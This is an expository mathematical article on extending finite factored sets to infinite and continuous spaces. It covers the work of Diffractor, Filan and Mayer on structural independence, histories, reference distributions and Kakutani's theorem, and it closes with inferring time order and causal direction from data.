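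### The theorem in one direction

Diffractor proved soundness much as in the finite case, because the probability of a product of two sets of entries is still the product of their probabilities. The resulting independence equation holds trivially when the event Z = z has probability zero. Every value of a continuous variable may have probability zero, so Diffractor would have liked a version with conditional probabilities.

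Diffractor could not prove completeness. Garrabrant's 2021 proof represents an event by a polynomial with one term per outcome. For sets of natural numbers, the polynomial would have uncountably many terms, each a product of infinitely many symbols, and the usual results about factoring polynomials don't apply. Diffractor instead split each event directly into the smallest blocks of coordinates whose product gives the event. The blocks still characterise orthogonality, but Diffractor found no way to derive the required match between blocks from independence.

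The later proof by Garrabrant and colleagues also fails. It follows a straight line from one distribution to another and relies on the probabilities along the line being polynomials in the position λ. Suppose every number is certainly out of the set at λ = 0 and certainly in it at λ = 1. The probability that the set is all of ℕ is then λ · λ · λ · …, which is 0 for every λ below 1 and 1 at λ = 1, so it is not a polynomial in λ.

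Diffractor thought it fairly plausible that completeness holds anyway. Without conditioning, it does, and this follows from the finite theorem. If an index i is in the histories of both X and Y, then there are outcomes s and s′ that differ only at i and give different values of X, and t and t′ that differ only at i and give different values of Y. We replace the entries of s and s′ beyond the first n indices with those of t. If n is large enough, this changes s and s′ so little that X, which is continuous, still takes different values on them. All four outcomes now agree beyond the first n indices. We fix those later entries and let each of the first n indices take only the values it has in the four outcomes. This gives a finite factored space in which i is in both histories, so X and Y are dependent under some factorizing distribution. That distribution also factorizes on the full space.

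With conditioning, however, completeness fails, and Garrabrant's two sets give a counterexample. Let Z be the whole set of numbers, except that ∅ and ℕ have the same value. Diffractor's rules permit Z because joining two points of a compact metrizable space gives a Hausdorff quotient, much as joining the ends of an interval makes a circle. Let X indicate whether 1 is in the set, and Y whether 2 is.

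Z takes the same value on ∅ and ℕ, and given that value, either all the numbers are in the set or none are. As with two coins that match, the histories of X and Y then contain every index. But every factorizing distribution gives probability zero to ∅ or to ℕ. If the shared value has positive probability, only one of the two sets can occur, so X and Y are constant given that value. They are also constant given any other value of Z. So X and Y are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution, but not structurally independent given Z.

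Restricting to permitted variables therefore removes the obstacle only when we don't condition. Mayer later avoided the obstacle by fixing a reference distribution and ignoring events that have probability zero under it, and left the case without a reference distribution to future work.

### No thresholds on an interval

The restriction also excludes many ordinary variables. Suppose one factor is a temperature between −50 and 50 degrees. Whether it is above 30 is not a permitted variable, because 30.1, 30.01, 30.001 and so on are all above 30 but their limit, 30, is not. Whether it is 30 or above is not permitted either, because 29.9, 29.99, 29.999 and so on are all below 30 but their limit is not.

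No other yes-or-no question about the temperature is permitted. Both parts of a permitted two-part partition must be closed, but an interval is connected, so it can't be split into two disjoint nonempty closed parts. Products of intervals are also connected, so if every factor in a model is an interval, the only permitted variables with finitely many values are constants.

We can ask how many degrees the temperature is above 30, counting anything lower as zero, because this amount changes continuously. But we again cannot ask whether the amount is zero. So a function of a permitted variable is not always permitted, which is a serious loss for a framework meant to treat every derived variable as a variable in its own right. We also lose a tool often used in the finite theory, replacing a variable X with the yes-or-no variables "X = x".

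On the space of sets of natural numbers, the permitted yes-or-no questions are exactly those that depend on finitely many numbers, such as whether 7 is in the set. A permitted variable can depend on all the factors only if it has infinitely many values. One that does is the smallest number in the set, with "none" as the value for the empty set.

One could add a threshold at 30 by cutting the interval there and giving each piece its own endpoint, so that "30 from below" and "30 from above" become different outcomes. Such cuts have to be made when building the model, and they can't provide every threshold at once, because a compact metrizable space has only countably many subsets that are both open and closed and so permits at most countably many yes-or-no questions.

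### Filan's countable version

In a compact space, a factor can't have the natural numbers as its values unless we add a limit point such as infinity. Daniel Filan had independently worked on a version without this restriction. According to *Countably Factored Spaces*, he generalized all the results of the 2021 work to countable sets, including both directions of the theorem. These sets need no topology, but they can have only finitely many nontrivial factors, because infinitely many would give uncountably many outcomes.

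Completeness was difficult for Filan too, and Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, contributed several essential parts of the proof. They replaced polynomials with power series, which can have infinitely many terms. For two factors whose values are natural numbers, with symbols a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, the event that the values are equal becomes

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Each term still contains only one symbol per factor, which makes these series much easier to handle than the sums that Diffractor faced.

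Filan does not seem to have published this work. The AI Alignment Forum's list of posts on finite factored sets includes his two worked examples and the podcast interview, but no countable version. Diffractor's short description appears to be the only public account.

The result is easy to check with the later proof by Garrabrant and colleagues. With finitely many factors, probabilities along the straight line between two distributions are polynomials in λ, even if each factor has infinitely many values. Where the proof gives every value equal probability, any distribution that gives every value positive probability also works. This confirms Garrabrant's conjecture about finitely many factors when the set is countable. The argument doesn't settle the conjecture for a factor with uncountably many values, such as a temperature, because no distribution can give all of them positive probability.

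## Continuous variables and conditioning on events of probability zero

Diffractor kept infinite factored spaces manageable by disallowing most questions about them, including whether a temperature is above 30 degrees. Mayer instead allowed every variable whose events have probabilities, including thresholds like this one, but ignored events of probability zero. He developed this approach in three posts in the autumn of 2023 and then in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, which first appeared in December 2024 and grew out of a master's thesis at Bonn.

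Mayer argued for continuous variables using the example of a plot of real-valued data in which every point lies almost on the diagonal. With enough such evidence, one might want to infer a further variable from the pattern, and that variable would have uncountably many values.

### The trouble with single values

In a finite factored space, we test whether X and Y are structurally independent given Z by computing the histories of X and Y given Z = z, for each value z. If Z is a temperature, every exact value has probability zero. The usual formula for conditional probability, P(A ∩ {Z = z}) / P(Z = z), then gives 0/0, so it doesn't define any conditional probabilities to compare with the histories.

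We could instead condition on Z lying within a small distance of z and let the distance shrink. This works in most ordinary cases, but the answer depends on which variable we use. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose we learn that they are equal. We can express this event as their difference being 0 or their ratio being 1. The outcomes with a difference close to 0 form a strip of constant width along the diagonal of the unit square, so conditioning on the difference gives a probability of ½ that U₁ is below ½. The outcomes with a ratio close to 1 form a wedge that widens from the origin in proportion to U₁, so conditioning on the ratio gives a probability of only ¼.

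So the probability that U₁ is below ½, given that the two numbers are equal, depends on which variable somebody observed. Probability theory deals with this by treating P(A | Z) as a function of Z. For any event D determined by the value of Z, the integral of this function over D must equal P(A ∩ D). This requirement determines the function except on a set of values with probability zero. For example, we could change P(A | Z) at the single value Z = 0.3, and the new function would still meet the requirement.

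Histories given Z have to work the same way. We can only ask for a rule that assigns a history to every value of Z, and two rules count as the same if the set of values where they differ has probability zero. So it makes no sense to ask for the history given Z = 0.3 on its own.

### Null sets and the reference distribution

Mayer's theory uses a few terms from measure theory. A sigma-algebra is the collection of events that have probabilities. It contains the complement of each of its events and the union of any countable list of them. On an interval, it usually leaves out subsets that are too irregular to have a length. A variable is measurable if the events about its value belong to the sigma-algebra. Almost any variable one can write down is measurable.

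A null set is an event of probability zero, and a statement holds almost surely if its exceptions form a null set. A union of countably many null sets is also a null set, but a union of uncountably many may not be. For example, each point of an interval has length zero, but the whole interval has positive length. Several steps below therefore depend on replacing an uncountable collection with a countable one.

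Which events are null depends on the distribution. The event U₁ = ½ is null if U₁ is uniform, but not if U₁ is a coin flip with values 0 and ½. Mayer therefore fixes one factorizing distribution P, called the reference distribution or reference measure, and then considers only the factorizing distributions that give probability zero to every null set of P. If P has finitely many coordinates and each is uniform, these are exactly the factorizing distributions in which every coordinate has a probability density.

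The reference affects the theory only through its null sets, so any density that is positive throughout an interval can replace a uniform one. A reference can also combine a density with single values that have positive probability. For daily rainfall, it could give zero a positive probability and spread the rest over the positive amounts.

### Index sets that vary with the outcome

Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Let X be U₁ if U₃ is below ½ and U₂ otherwise, and let Y be whichever of U₁ and U₂ is left over. If we know U₃, we know which coordinate each variable copies:

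| Value of U₃ | History of X given U₃ | History of Y given U₃ |
|---|---|---|
| below ½ | {1} | {2} |
| ½ or above | {2} | {1} |

The histories are disjoint in both rows, as they should be, because X and Y are independent given U₃ whatever distributions the coordinates have. Fixed index sets cannot express this independence, because the set for X and the set for Y would each have to contain both 1 and 2 to work for every value of U₃, and would therefore overlap.

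Mayer therefore uses random index sets. A random index set J assigns a set of indices to each outcome, such that "i is in J" is an event for every index i. When we condition on Z, we also require J to be a function of Z, so that outcomes with the same value of Z have the same index set.

Without this requirement, we could use the same rule for X when we condition on nothing. J would then be {1} or {2}, depending on U₃, and would never contain 3, so X would count as structurally independent of U₃. But if U₁ tends to be larger than U₂, then X tends to be larger when U₃ is below ½, so X and U₃ are dependent. The rule uses U₃ to choose between {1} and {2}, which is valid only if we condition on U₃. Without conditioning, the history of X is the fixed set {1, 2, 3}.

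To define a smallest random index set, we need to compare two of them. With countably many indices, we can say that J is almost surely contained in K if J ⊆ K has probability 1. With uncountably many, J ⊆ K may not be an event. For example, suppose there is one index for each point of the interval from 0 to 1. Let V be uniform on this interval, let J contain only the index V, and let K be a fixed set of points that is too irregular to have a length. Then J is contained in K exactly when V lies in K, which has no defined probability.

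The comparison therefore has to be made index by index. J is almost surely contained in K if, for each index i, the event that i is in J but not in K is null. For countably many indices, this is equivalent to J being a subset of K with probability one, because a countable union of null sets is null. For uncountably many, it is a weaker condition. For example, the set J = {V} always has one element, but each fixed index belongs to it with probability zero, so J counts as almost surely empty. This is reasonable because any event in the product's sigma-algebra depends on only countably many coordinates, and J almost surely contains none of them.

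### The history given a continuous variable

*A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* had covered infinite spaces, but only without conditioning. Mayer solved the conditional case in October 2023. On GreaterWrong, his definition is dated three days after the counterexample that shows why it has to be so elaborate.

For a random index set J, let U_J be the list that contains Uᵢ at each position i in J and a blank everywhere else, and let J′ be the complement of J. A random index set J that is a function of Z generates X given Z if it meets two conditions:

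- X is almost surely a function of U_J and Z.
- U_J and U_J′ are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution that has the same null sets as P.

The history H(X | Z) is the smallest random index set that generates X given Z, where "smallest" means that every other generating set almost surely contains it.

The first condition is the old requirement that J determine X. The second replaces the requirement that the conditioning event be a product of its J-entries and its remaining entries. Although the second condition covers infinitely many distributions, checking it for P alone is enough. Moving from P to another such distribution multiplies the density of each outcome by one weight per coordinate. The product of these weights splits into a factor for J and a factor for J′, so if the two groups of coordinates are independent given Z under P, they are also independent given Z under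 the new distribution.

If the space is finite and the reference gives every outcome positive probability, the new definition yields the same histories as the old one, because the two groups are then independent given Z = z exactly when that event has the product shape.

The mean example also works with continuous variables. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 again. X is now the pair (U₁, U₂), Y is its mean, and Z is Y + U₃. Given Y, each of the first two coordinates determines the other, so H(X | Y) is {1, 2} almost surely. Z is then a known number plus U₃, so H(Z | Y) is {3}. Given X, Y is constant, so its history is empty. X and Z are therefore structurally independent given Y, and so are Y and Z given X, as with the coins.

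Conditioning on Z is simpler with uniform coordinates than with coins, where the histories varied with the value of Z. No value of Z strictly between 0 and 2 determines any of the three coordinates, and each coordinate is a function of Z and the other two. Only the empty set and {1, 2, 3} therefore satisfy the independence condition, so X, Y and the noise all have history {1, 2, 3} given Z, almost surely.

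### Why the shape of an event is not enough

Mayer's first counterexample rules out a simpler definition that doesn't use probabilities. That definition would check, for each value z, whether the set of outcomes with Z = z is a product, as in the finite case.

Let U₁ and U₂ each be uniform on two separate intervals, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 2 to 3. The outcomes form four unit squares. Z lays these squares on top of one another, with some stretching, so that each value of Z comes from exactly one point in each square. For numbers a and b between 0 and 1, the outcomes with Z = (a, b) are those where U₁ is a or s and U₂ is b or t, with

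s = 2 + ab + (1 − b)a² and t = 2 + ab + (1 − a)b².

All four combinations occur, so the outcomes with Z = (a, b) form the product {a, s} × {b, t}. By the finite test, {1} disintegrates this set. For every value of Z, the history of U₁ would be {1} and the history of U₂ would be {2}, so U₁ and U₂ would be structurally independent given Z.

They are nevertheless dependent. Take a = b = ½, so that s and t are both 2.375. To find the conditional probabilities, we draw a tiny square around the value (½, ½) and look at the outcomes that Z sends into it. They form four tiny patches, one in each large square, and the conditional probability of each of the four points is proportional to the area of its patch. Moving a by a small amount moves s by the same amount, and likewise for b and t, so three of the patches have the same area as the tiny square. In the fourth patch both coordinates are stretched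 versions. Because s also depends slightly on b, and t on a, this patch is skewed, and its relative area is

1 · 1 − ¼ · ¼ = 15/16.

The conditional probabilities are therefore:

| | U₂ = 0.5 | U₂ = 2.375 |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ = 0.5 | 16/63 | 16/63 |
| U₁ = 2.375 | 16/63 | 15/63 |

If U₂ is 0.5, U₁ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.375. If U₂ is 2.375, U₁ is 0.5 with probability 16/31, or about 51.6%. The difference is small, but it is there for every value of Z with a and b strictly between 0 and 1. (Mayer's post multiplies the wrong pairs of derivatives when it checks this point, but the conclusion is right.)

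A different factorizing distribution wouldn't remove the dependence either. Reweighting U₁ multiplies a row of the table by a number, and reweighting U₂ multiplies a column. Neither changes the ratio of the product of the two diagonal entries to the product of the other two. This ratio stays at 15/16, and independence would require it to be 1. The true histories of U₁ and U₂ given Z are therefore both {1, 2} almost surely. The coordinates are dependent because of how Z spreads probability over its neighbouring values, and the set of outcomes with Z = z does not contain this information.

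### Why the null sets have to be fixed in advance

The same four squares show why we need a reference distribution. Suppose we required a generating set to work under all factorizing distributions, including those that give single points positive probability. Let z₀ be one value of Z, and let J be {1} when Z = z₀ and {1, 2} otherwise.

This J generates U₁ given Z. If a distribution gives Z = z₀ probability zero, the exception at z₀ makes no difference. Under any other distribution, the event Z = z₀ has positive probability and a product shape, so U₁ and U₂ are independent given it.

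We can build such a J for every z₀. A smallest generating set would have to be contained in every such J, so it could not contain the index 2 at any value of Z. But {1} doesn't generate U₁ given Z, because U₁ and U₂ are dependent given Z under the uniform distribution. So without fixed null sets, no smallest generating set exists, and U₁ has no history given Z.

If we fix the uniform distribution as the reference, each z₀ has probability zero, so each of these sets is almost surely equal to {1, 2}. They are then no longer distinct candidates for the smallest set.

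### Why a smallest set now exists

Mayer's proof that a history exists has the same outline as the proof for the finite case. It starts with two generating sets, J and K, and shows that their intersection is also a generating set.

At each value of Z, J and K divide the coordinates into four groups: those in both, those only in J, those only in K and those in neither. Given Z, the first two groups are independent of the last two because J generates X, and the first and third are independent of the second and fourth because K does. It follows that all four groups are mutually independent given Z, so the coordinates in J ∩ K are independent of all the others, as the second condition requires.

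For the first condition, suppose we know Z and the coordinates in J ∩ K. Then X is a function of the coordinates in J but not K, and also a function of the coordinates in K but not J. These two groups are independent, so X is independent of itself. This is possible only if X is almost surely constant, so Z and the coordinates in J ∩ K determine X. In the finite proof, we mixed the entries of two outcomes and checked that the results stayed in the event. We can't do that here, because the outcomes we mixed could all belong to a null set.

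The next step extends this to countably many generating sets by taking limits. For every n, X is a function of Z and the coordinates in the intersection of the first n sets. Given Z and the coordinates in the intersection of all the sets, X is independent of any coordinates that eventually drop out of these intersections, and so again independent of itself. The proof of Kolmogorov's zero-one law uses the same idea.

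There may be uncountably many generating sets, however, and intersecting all of them would bring back the problem with null sets. Even with a reference distribution, for each z₀ there is a generating set that leaves out an index only when Z = z₀. Each omission affects only a null set, but intersecting these generating sets would remove the index everywhere.

Mayer avoids this by showing that countably many sets are enough. For a fixed index i, each generating set J removes i on some event. We choose generating sets one at a time, each removing i from nearly as much of the remaining probability as any generating set can. The amounts removed add up to at most 1, so the amount that any further set could remove shrinks to zero. After countably many choices, any other generating set would remove i only on a further null set.

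With finitely or countably many indices, we do this for each index and intersect all the chosen sets. There are still only countably many of these sets, so their intersection generates X given Z, and every other generating set almost surely contains it. If there are uncountably many indices but X and Z are real-valued, X and Z together depend on only countably many coordinates, so we can discard the others at the start.

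### The theorem for general variables

Mayer announced the main result in *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* in November 2023, for finitely many coordinates that can each have any measurable space of values. He gave two reasons why a theorem of this kind shows that orthogonality is the right notion. Whatever is structurally independent should be independent under every choice of distribution, and subject to that, orthogonality should cover as much as possible. *A Theory of Structural Independence* also allows infinitely many coordinates. Its version of the theorem is:

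H(X | Z) and H(Y | Z) are almost surely disjoint if and only if X and Y are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution that gives probability zero to all the null sets of P.

Soundness follows almost directly from the definition of history. Let J be the history of X given Z. If the histories of X and Y given Z are disjoint, the history of Y lies in J′. X is a function of U_J and Z, and Y is a function of U_J′ and Z. Since U_J and U_J′ are independent given Z, X and Y are too. This covers the distributions with the same null sets as P. Any other distribution in the theorem also differs from P by one weight per coordinate, although some weights may be zero, and U_J and U_J′ remain independent given Z.

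Completeness again depends on irrelevance, where a coordinate is irrelevant to an event if its odds make no difference to that event. Let A be an event about X and B an event about Y, and assume A and B are independent given Z under all the distributions in the theorem. A coordinate can now be relevant to A for some values of Z and irrelevant for others, as U₁ was to X in the example with the switch at ½. The set of relevant coordinates is therefore a random index set.

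### No coordinate is relevant to both events

Let Q and Q* be two of these distributions that differ only in coordinate i, and let R be their average. R also factorizes. Given Z, the probabilities under R are mixtures of those under Q and Q*, with weights w and 1 − w that depend on the value of Z. A and B are independent given Z under all three distributions. Writing this out for R and simplifying gives

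w(1 − w) · (Q(A | Z) − Q*(A | Z)) · (Q(B | Z) − Q*(B | Z)) = 0

for almost every value of Z. If both distributions allow a value, w lies strictly between 0 and 1, so one of the differences must be zero. The change in coordinate i therefore can't affect both events there. This is the finite calculation carried out separately at each value of Z.

We must also rule out the case where one pair of distributions shows that i matters to A at certain values of Z and another pair shows that i matters to B at the same values. As before, we move in a straight line from the first pair to the second. With finitely many coordinates and Z held fixed, each difference becomes a polynomial in the position λ when multiplied by its denominators. The product of the two polynomials is zero at every λ, so one of them is zero everywhere, which contradicts what one of the pairs showed.

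The equation above may fail on a different null set for each λ, and the union of uncountably many null sets need not be null. It is enough to use rational values of λ. These are countable, so the union of their null sets is null, and there are infinitely many of them, so a polynomial that is zero at every rational λ is zero everywhere.

### The history consists of the relevant coordinates

Irrelevance and history are dual to each other: at almost every value of Z, the history contains exactly the coordinates that are not irrelevant.

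Suppose first that i lies outside the history J of A given Z. Changing the distribution of coordinate i multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight that depends only on Uᵢ. Given Z, the weight is independent of A, because A depends on U_J and the weight depends on U_J′. The weight therefore cancels from the conditional probability of A, and i is irrelevant.

For the converse, let L be the set of irrelevant coordinates and K the set of relevant ones, both of which may vary with Z. We need to show that K generates A given Z.

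If no reweighting of a coordinate affects the probability of A given Z, then A is independent of that coordinate given Z. We can reweight several irrelevant coordinates in turn without changing A's probability given Z, so A is independent of all the coordinates in L together, given Z. The finite proof needed care at this step to keep C possible. Here we can choose positive weights, which never make a possible value of Z impossible.

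Now let D be any event about the coordinates in L. A and D are independent given Z under every distribution in the theorem, so no coordinate is relevant to both. The coordinates in K are relevant to A, so they are irrelevant to D. The reasoning we applied to A then shows that D is independent of the coordinates in K given Z. Since D was arbitrary, the coordinates in K and those in L are independent given Z.

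It remains to show that K and Z determine A. The finite proof compared two outcomes by giving each probability 1, which isn't possible if the reference gives single outcomes probability zero. We can instead reweight the coordinates in K. A is independent of the coordinates in L given Z under every such reweighting, so it stays independent of them once we also know the coordinates in K. Only the coordinates in L could then still affect whether A happens, so A is independent of itself. Its probability is therefore 0 or 1, so K and Z determine whether A happens.

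So K generates A given Z, and the history of A lies inside K. The same holds for B, and no coordinate is relevant to both, so their histories are almost surely disjoint. If a variable's events come from a countable list, as they do for any real-valued variable, we take the union of the histories of the events on that list.

### Infinitely many coordinates and Kakutani's theorem

With infinitely many coordinates, it is no longer obvious which distributions the theorem covers. Suppose the reference distribution P describes an infinite sequence of independent fair coin flips, and Q is the same except that each coin shows 1 with probability 0.6. Seeing one flip cannot distinguish P from Q with certainty, because both outcomes are possible under each. But by the law of large numbers, the long-run share of 1s is almost surely 50% under P and 60% under Q. The event that the share is 60% therefore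 has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the theorem does not cover Q.

A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani settles such cases. Suppose that for each coordinate separately, Q gives probability zero to the null sets of P. Then either the same holds for the whole infinite product, or some event has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P. There is nothing in between. To find out which, we take the densities fᵢ of Q's coordinates relative to those of P, and compute

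∏ E(√fᵢ),

where E is the average under P. Q belongs to the theorem's distributions exactly when this product is positive.

Suppose every coin is fair under P, and the nth coin shows 1 with probability ½ + εₙ under Q. The product is positive when the sum of the squares of the εₙ is finite. So εₙ can be 1/(4n) but not 1/(4√n), although both shrink to zero. If there are uncountably many coordinates, Q can differ from P in only countably many of them.

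The proof of completeness requires this because, with infinitely many coordinates, probabilities along a straight line are no longer polynomials. The earlier example was a line from a random set that is certainly empty to one that certainly contains every number. No reference distribution allows both ends, because it would have to give positive probability to both the empty set and the set of all numbers, and no factorizing distribution does.

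We can return to the finite case for the distributions that a reference allows. If such a distribution Q passes Kakutani's test, we can give every coordinate after the nth its reference distribution, and for large n this changes the probabilities of all events by as little as we like. A coordinate that is relevant to A under some pair of distributions is therefore also relevant under a pair that differs from P in only finitely many coordinates. The probabilities are again polynomials along a line between two such pairs.

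### What depends on the reference

The theorem has the same form as in the finite case, but it quantifies over fewer distributions. Suppose the reference makes U₁ uniform, and let X be 1 if U₁ is exactly ½ and 0 otherwise. X is almost surely 0 under the reference, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of itself. Under a distribution that gives U₁ = ½ a probability of 50%, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is not independent of itself. The theorem still holds because it excludes distributions like this one, which give positive probability to a null set of the reference.

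We can't avoid this by choosing a reference distribution broad enough for all distributions, because it would have to give positive probability to every point that has positive probability under some distribution. An interval has uncountably many such points, and a single distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. Mayer leaves a theory without a reference distribution to future work, and his example with the four squares shows that such a theory could not use the present definition of history.

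The reference can also change the order of variables in time. In the finite theory, a lamp comes strictly after its switch if the space includes outcomes in which the bulb has burnt out, even if these have probability zero. In Mayer's theory, those outcomes must have positive probability under the reference. Otherwise the lamp is almost surely a function of the switch, and the two have the same history.

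Ignoring null sets deals with the infinite examples that troubled Garrabrant. Whether a random set of numbers is finite is almost surely constant under any reference, by the zero-one law, so its empty history is correct. His other two questions are whether the set is empty and whether it contains every number. The answer to at least one of them is almost surely "no", so that question has an empty history and the two are structurally independent. Garrabrant wanted a definition under which they are not, and Mayer's theorem holds partly because his definition does not meet this requirement.

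The infinite versions differ mainly in which variables they allow and how many factors they can handle.

| Version | Spaces allowed | Variables allowed | Number of factors | Directions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Countably Factored Spaces* | Compact metrizable spaces | Continuous functions to such spaces | At most countably many | Soundness only; completeness fails when we condition |
| Filan's countable version | Countable sets | All | Finitely many | Both |
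| *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* | Any measurable spaces | All measurable ones | Finitely many | Both |
| *A Theory of Structural Independence* | Any measurable spaces, with a reference distribution | All measurable ones, up to null sets | Any number | Both, for distributions that respect the reference's null sets |

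## Inferring a factored space from data

So far we have taken the coordinates as given and derived which independences follow from them. To infer a factored space from data, we start with the observed distribution and look for coordinates that could have produced it.

A good fit isn't enough to choose a model, because a model with a single coordinate fits any distribution, as does a graph with an arrow between every two nodes. In both cases we can also require the model to imply every independence in the data. The single-coordinate model fails this requirement whenever two non-constant variables are independent.

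For graphs without hidden nodes, this leaves a short list of candidates, since there are only 25 directed acyclic graphs on three given nodes. For factored spaces, the list is infinite, because we can always add hidden coordinates. For example, if one coordinate is a coin toss, we can replace it with two or more hidden coins whose exclusive-or gives the same result, and the observed variables keep the same independences.

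In the post *Finite Factored Sets: Inferring Time* (2021), Garrabrant therefore asks what all the suitable models have in common, rather than picking one. An orthogonality database consists of two lists of triples (X, Y, Z) of partitions of the observations. In the first list, X and Y are structurally independent given Z, and in the second they are not. X comes before Y according to the database if X comes before Y in every model that agrees with both lists.

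### Ordering three bits

Garrabrant's larger example has three observed bits, X, Y and Z. Let V record whether X and Y match. The database contains six facts:

- X is independent of V.
- X and V are each independent of Z given Y.
- X and V are each dependent on Z when we condition on nothing.
- Z is not a function of Y.

So X comes strictly before Y, and Y strictly before Z. The argument for X and Y is the same as in the two-bit example, and it also shows that the history of Y is the union of the histories of X and V.

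To compare the histories of Y and Z, suppose we know Y. X then determines V, which links all the coordinates in Y's history to one another. Because Z is independent of X given Y, these coordinates can affect Z only by changing Y. Z does depend on X, so a change in Y must sometimes change Z, and every coordinate that can change Y can also change Z. Y's history is therefore contained in Z's. It is strictly smaller because Z is not a function of Y, so Z must also depend on a coordinate outside Y's history.

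Garrabrant's model for this database has twelve elements and a map that takes them to the eight strings, merging some. A commenter on GreaterWrong found a model with only eight elements, whose factors are X, V and whether the last two bits match. Only Garrabrant's model has hidden structure, but the order of the bits is the same in both.

A graph with only the nodes X, Y and Z can't determine this order, because X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all have the same d-separations. Adding V as a fourth node doesn't help a method that deletes links between independent variables. X and V together determine Y, so Y and Z are independent given X and V, and the method would delete the link between Y and Z.

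### Seventy-one billion triples

A graph method needs at most six independence tests for three bits, since there are three pairs and it can test each pair with or without conditioning on the remaining bit. The eight possible strings have 4,140 partitions, however, so a complete orthogonality database has to classify

4,140³ = 70,957,944,000

triples. Most of these entries are redundant, because independence between variables comes down to independence between their values. We therefore only need to consider an event C and two ways of splitting C into two parts. If every string has positive probability, the two splits can be independent only if each part of one overlaps both parts of the other. There are 20,853 such cases for eight observations, and they determine all 71 billion entries.

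Even with this reduction, the number of cases grows quickly. Four bits have 16 possible strings, which give about 17 billion cases, and each additional possible observation multiplies that number by more than five.

### Reading independence as structure

By soundness, a dependence in the true distribution is enough to put a triple in the second list. For the first list, we need to assume that every independence in the distribution is structural. This is the faithfulness condition applied to all derived variables instead of just the nodes of a graph.

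The strong completeness result of Garrabrant and colleagues partly supports this assumption. An independence is structural if it holds in every setting while the coordinates' probabilities vary freely between settings. With data from only one setting, an independence could be accidental, but only if the probabilities satisfy an exact polynomial equation, and the set of probabilities that do so has zero volume.

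With a finite sample, odds that almost satisfy the equation are also a problem. The first of two coins is independent of whether they match if the second coin is fair. If we choose the second coin's probability of showing 0 uniformly at random, there is a 2% chance that it is within 0.01 of ½. If it is 0.51 and the first coin is fair, a standard test with 10,000 tosses would detect the dependence only about half the time. Three bits require thousands of tests, each with its own range of odds that almost produce independence, so it would be surprising to avoid them all.

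A single mistake of this kind can rule out every model or imply a false time order. Let X and Y be the results of flipping two separate coins, so that neither comes before the other, and let V be whether they match. Suppose we wrongly record X as independent of V. If we also correctly record X and Y as independent, no model fits the database, because Y and V together determine X. If chance fluctuations make X and Y look dependent instead, the database wrongly implies that X comes strictly before Y.

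Raising the threshold for calling two variables dependent makes the first error more common and the second less common. Neither of the December 2024 papers includes a statistical test or a bound on these errors.

### A causal direction from a sum

Mayer adapted Garrabrant's two-bit argument to structural causal models, where the conclusion is about an arrow rather than about structural time. We observe two real-valued variables, V₁ and V₂, neither of which is constant. They belong to a larger model that we can't see. Let

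Z = V₁ + V₂,

and suppose we find that V₁ is independent of Z. Mayer assumes that the distribution is in "general position", by which he means that this independence would remain if the noise variables had different distributions. His conclusion is that V₁ is an ancestor of V₂. If the model contains no other observed variables, V₁ is a parent of V₂.

Mayer leaves the equations open, but the simplest ones that fit are

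V₁ = U₁ and V₂ = U₂ − V₁.

Z is then just U₂, which is independent of U₁.

The proof doesn't rely on these particular equations. The general position assumption makes V₁ and Z structurally independent. Since Z and V₂ together determine V₁, the history of V₁ lies within that of V₂, as in the two-bit example, which uses exclusive-or instead of addition. The history of V₂ therefore includes V₁'s noise variable, U₁. Since U₁ enters the model only through the equation for V₁, it can affect V₂ only along arrows that start at V₁.

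A method restricted to the given nodes would find only that V₁ and V₂ are dependent. An arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause would explain this.

How much we learn from the sum depends heavily on the assumption of general position. Let U₁ and U₂ be normally distributed with variance 2 in the equations above. Now consider a model with the arrow reversed, in which V₂ is normal with variance 4 and

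V₁ = −½V₂ + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 1. If all the means are zero, the two models produce exactly the same joint distribution of V₁ and V₂, so no sample can distinguish them. General position rules out the reversed model, because V₁ and Z become dependent if the noise has variance 1.1.

The original model relies on an exact number too. If we change its second equation to V₂ = U₂ − 0.9V₁, V₁ and Z are no longer independent. This doesn't violate Mayer's assumption, which varies the noise but keeps the equations fixed. Keeping them fixed is reasonable if the −1 comes from a definition or a conservation law, for example when V₂ is what remains after V₁ is subtracted from a total. It is harder to justify if the coefficient just happens to be near −1.

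The proof also uses a lemma that requires every observed variable to depend on its own noise, which isn't repeated as a condition in the example. Without this condition, the arrow can point the other way. Let V₃ be a hidden coin toss, 0 or 1, let U₂ be 2 or 4, and let V₂ = U₂ − V₃, so that V₂ is a whole number from 1 to 4. Let V₁ be 1 if V₂ is odd and 0 if even.

V₁ + V₂ always equals U₂, so V₁ is independent of the sum whatever the probabilities. V₁ comes strictly before V₂ in structural time, since it depends only on the hidden coin. But V₁ is an effect of V₂, not a cause, so we can't infer a causal arrow from structural time here, just as we couldn't for the lamp that always follows its switch.

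### Two binary variables

Independence tests on two nodes can only show whether they are connected. Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, showed that the full joint distribution can reveal much more, even if both variables are binary. Let p₀₁ be the probability that A = 0 and B = 1, and likewise for the other three combinations, and let λ and ν be independent hidden bits. If all four combinations have positive probability, three simple structures each correspond to one equation. The last column gives the independence equivalent to each equation, where ⊕ means exclusive-or.

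| Structure | Equation | Equivalent independence |
|---|---|---|
| B = ν, A = B ⊕ λ | p₀₀p₀₁ = p₁₁p₁₀ | B and A ⊕ B |
| A = λ, B = A ⊕ ν | p₀₀p₁₀ = p₁₁p₀₁ | A and A ⊕ B |
| A = λ, B = ν | p₀₀p₁₁ = p₁₀p₀₁ | A and B |

These are the three pairs of variables in Garrabrant's two-bit example. Suppose B is 0 with probability 0.6 and A is a copy of B with a 10% chance of error. Then p₀₀ = 0.54, p₁₀ = 0.06, p₀₁ = 0.04 and p₁₁ = 0.36. Both sides of the first equation are 0.0216, while the other two equations fail, so the data fit an arrow from B to A. If B is instead 0 with probability 0.5, the first two equations both hold, and the data don't determine the arrow's direction.

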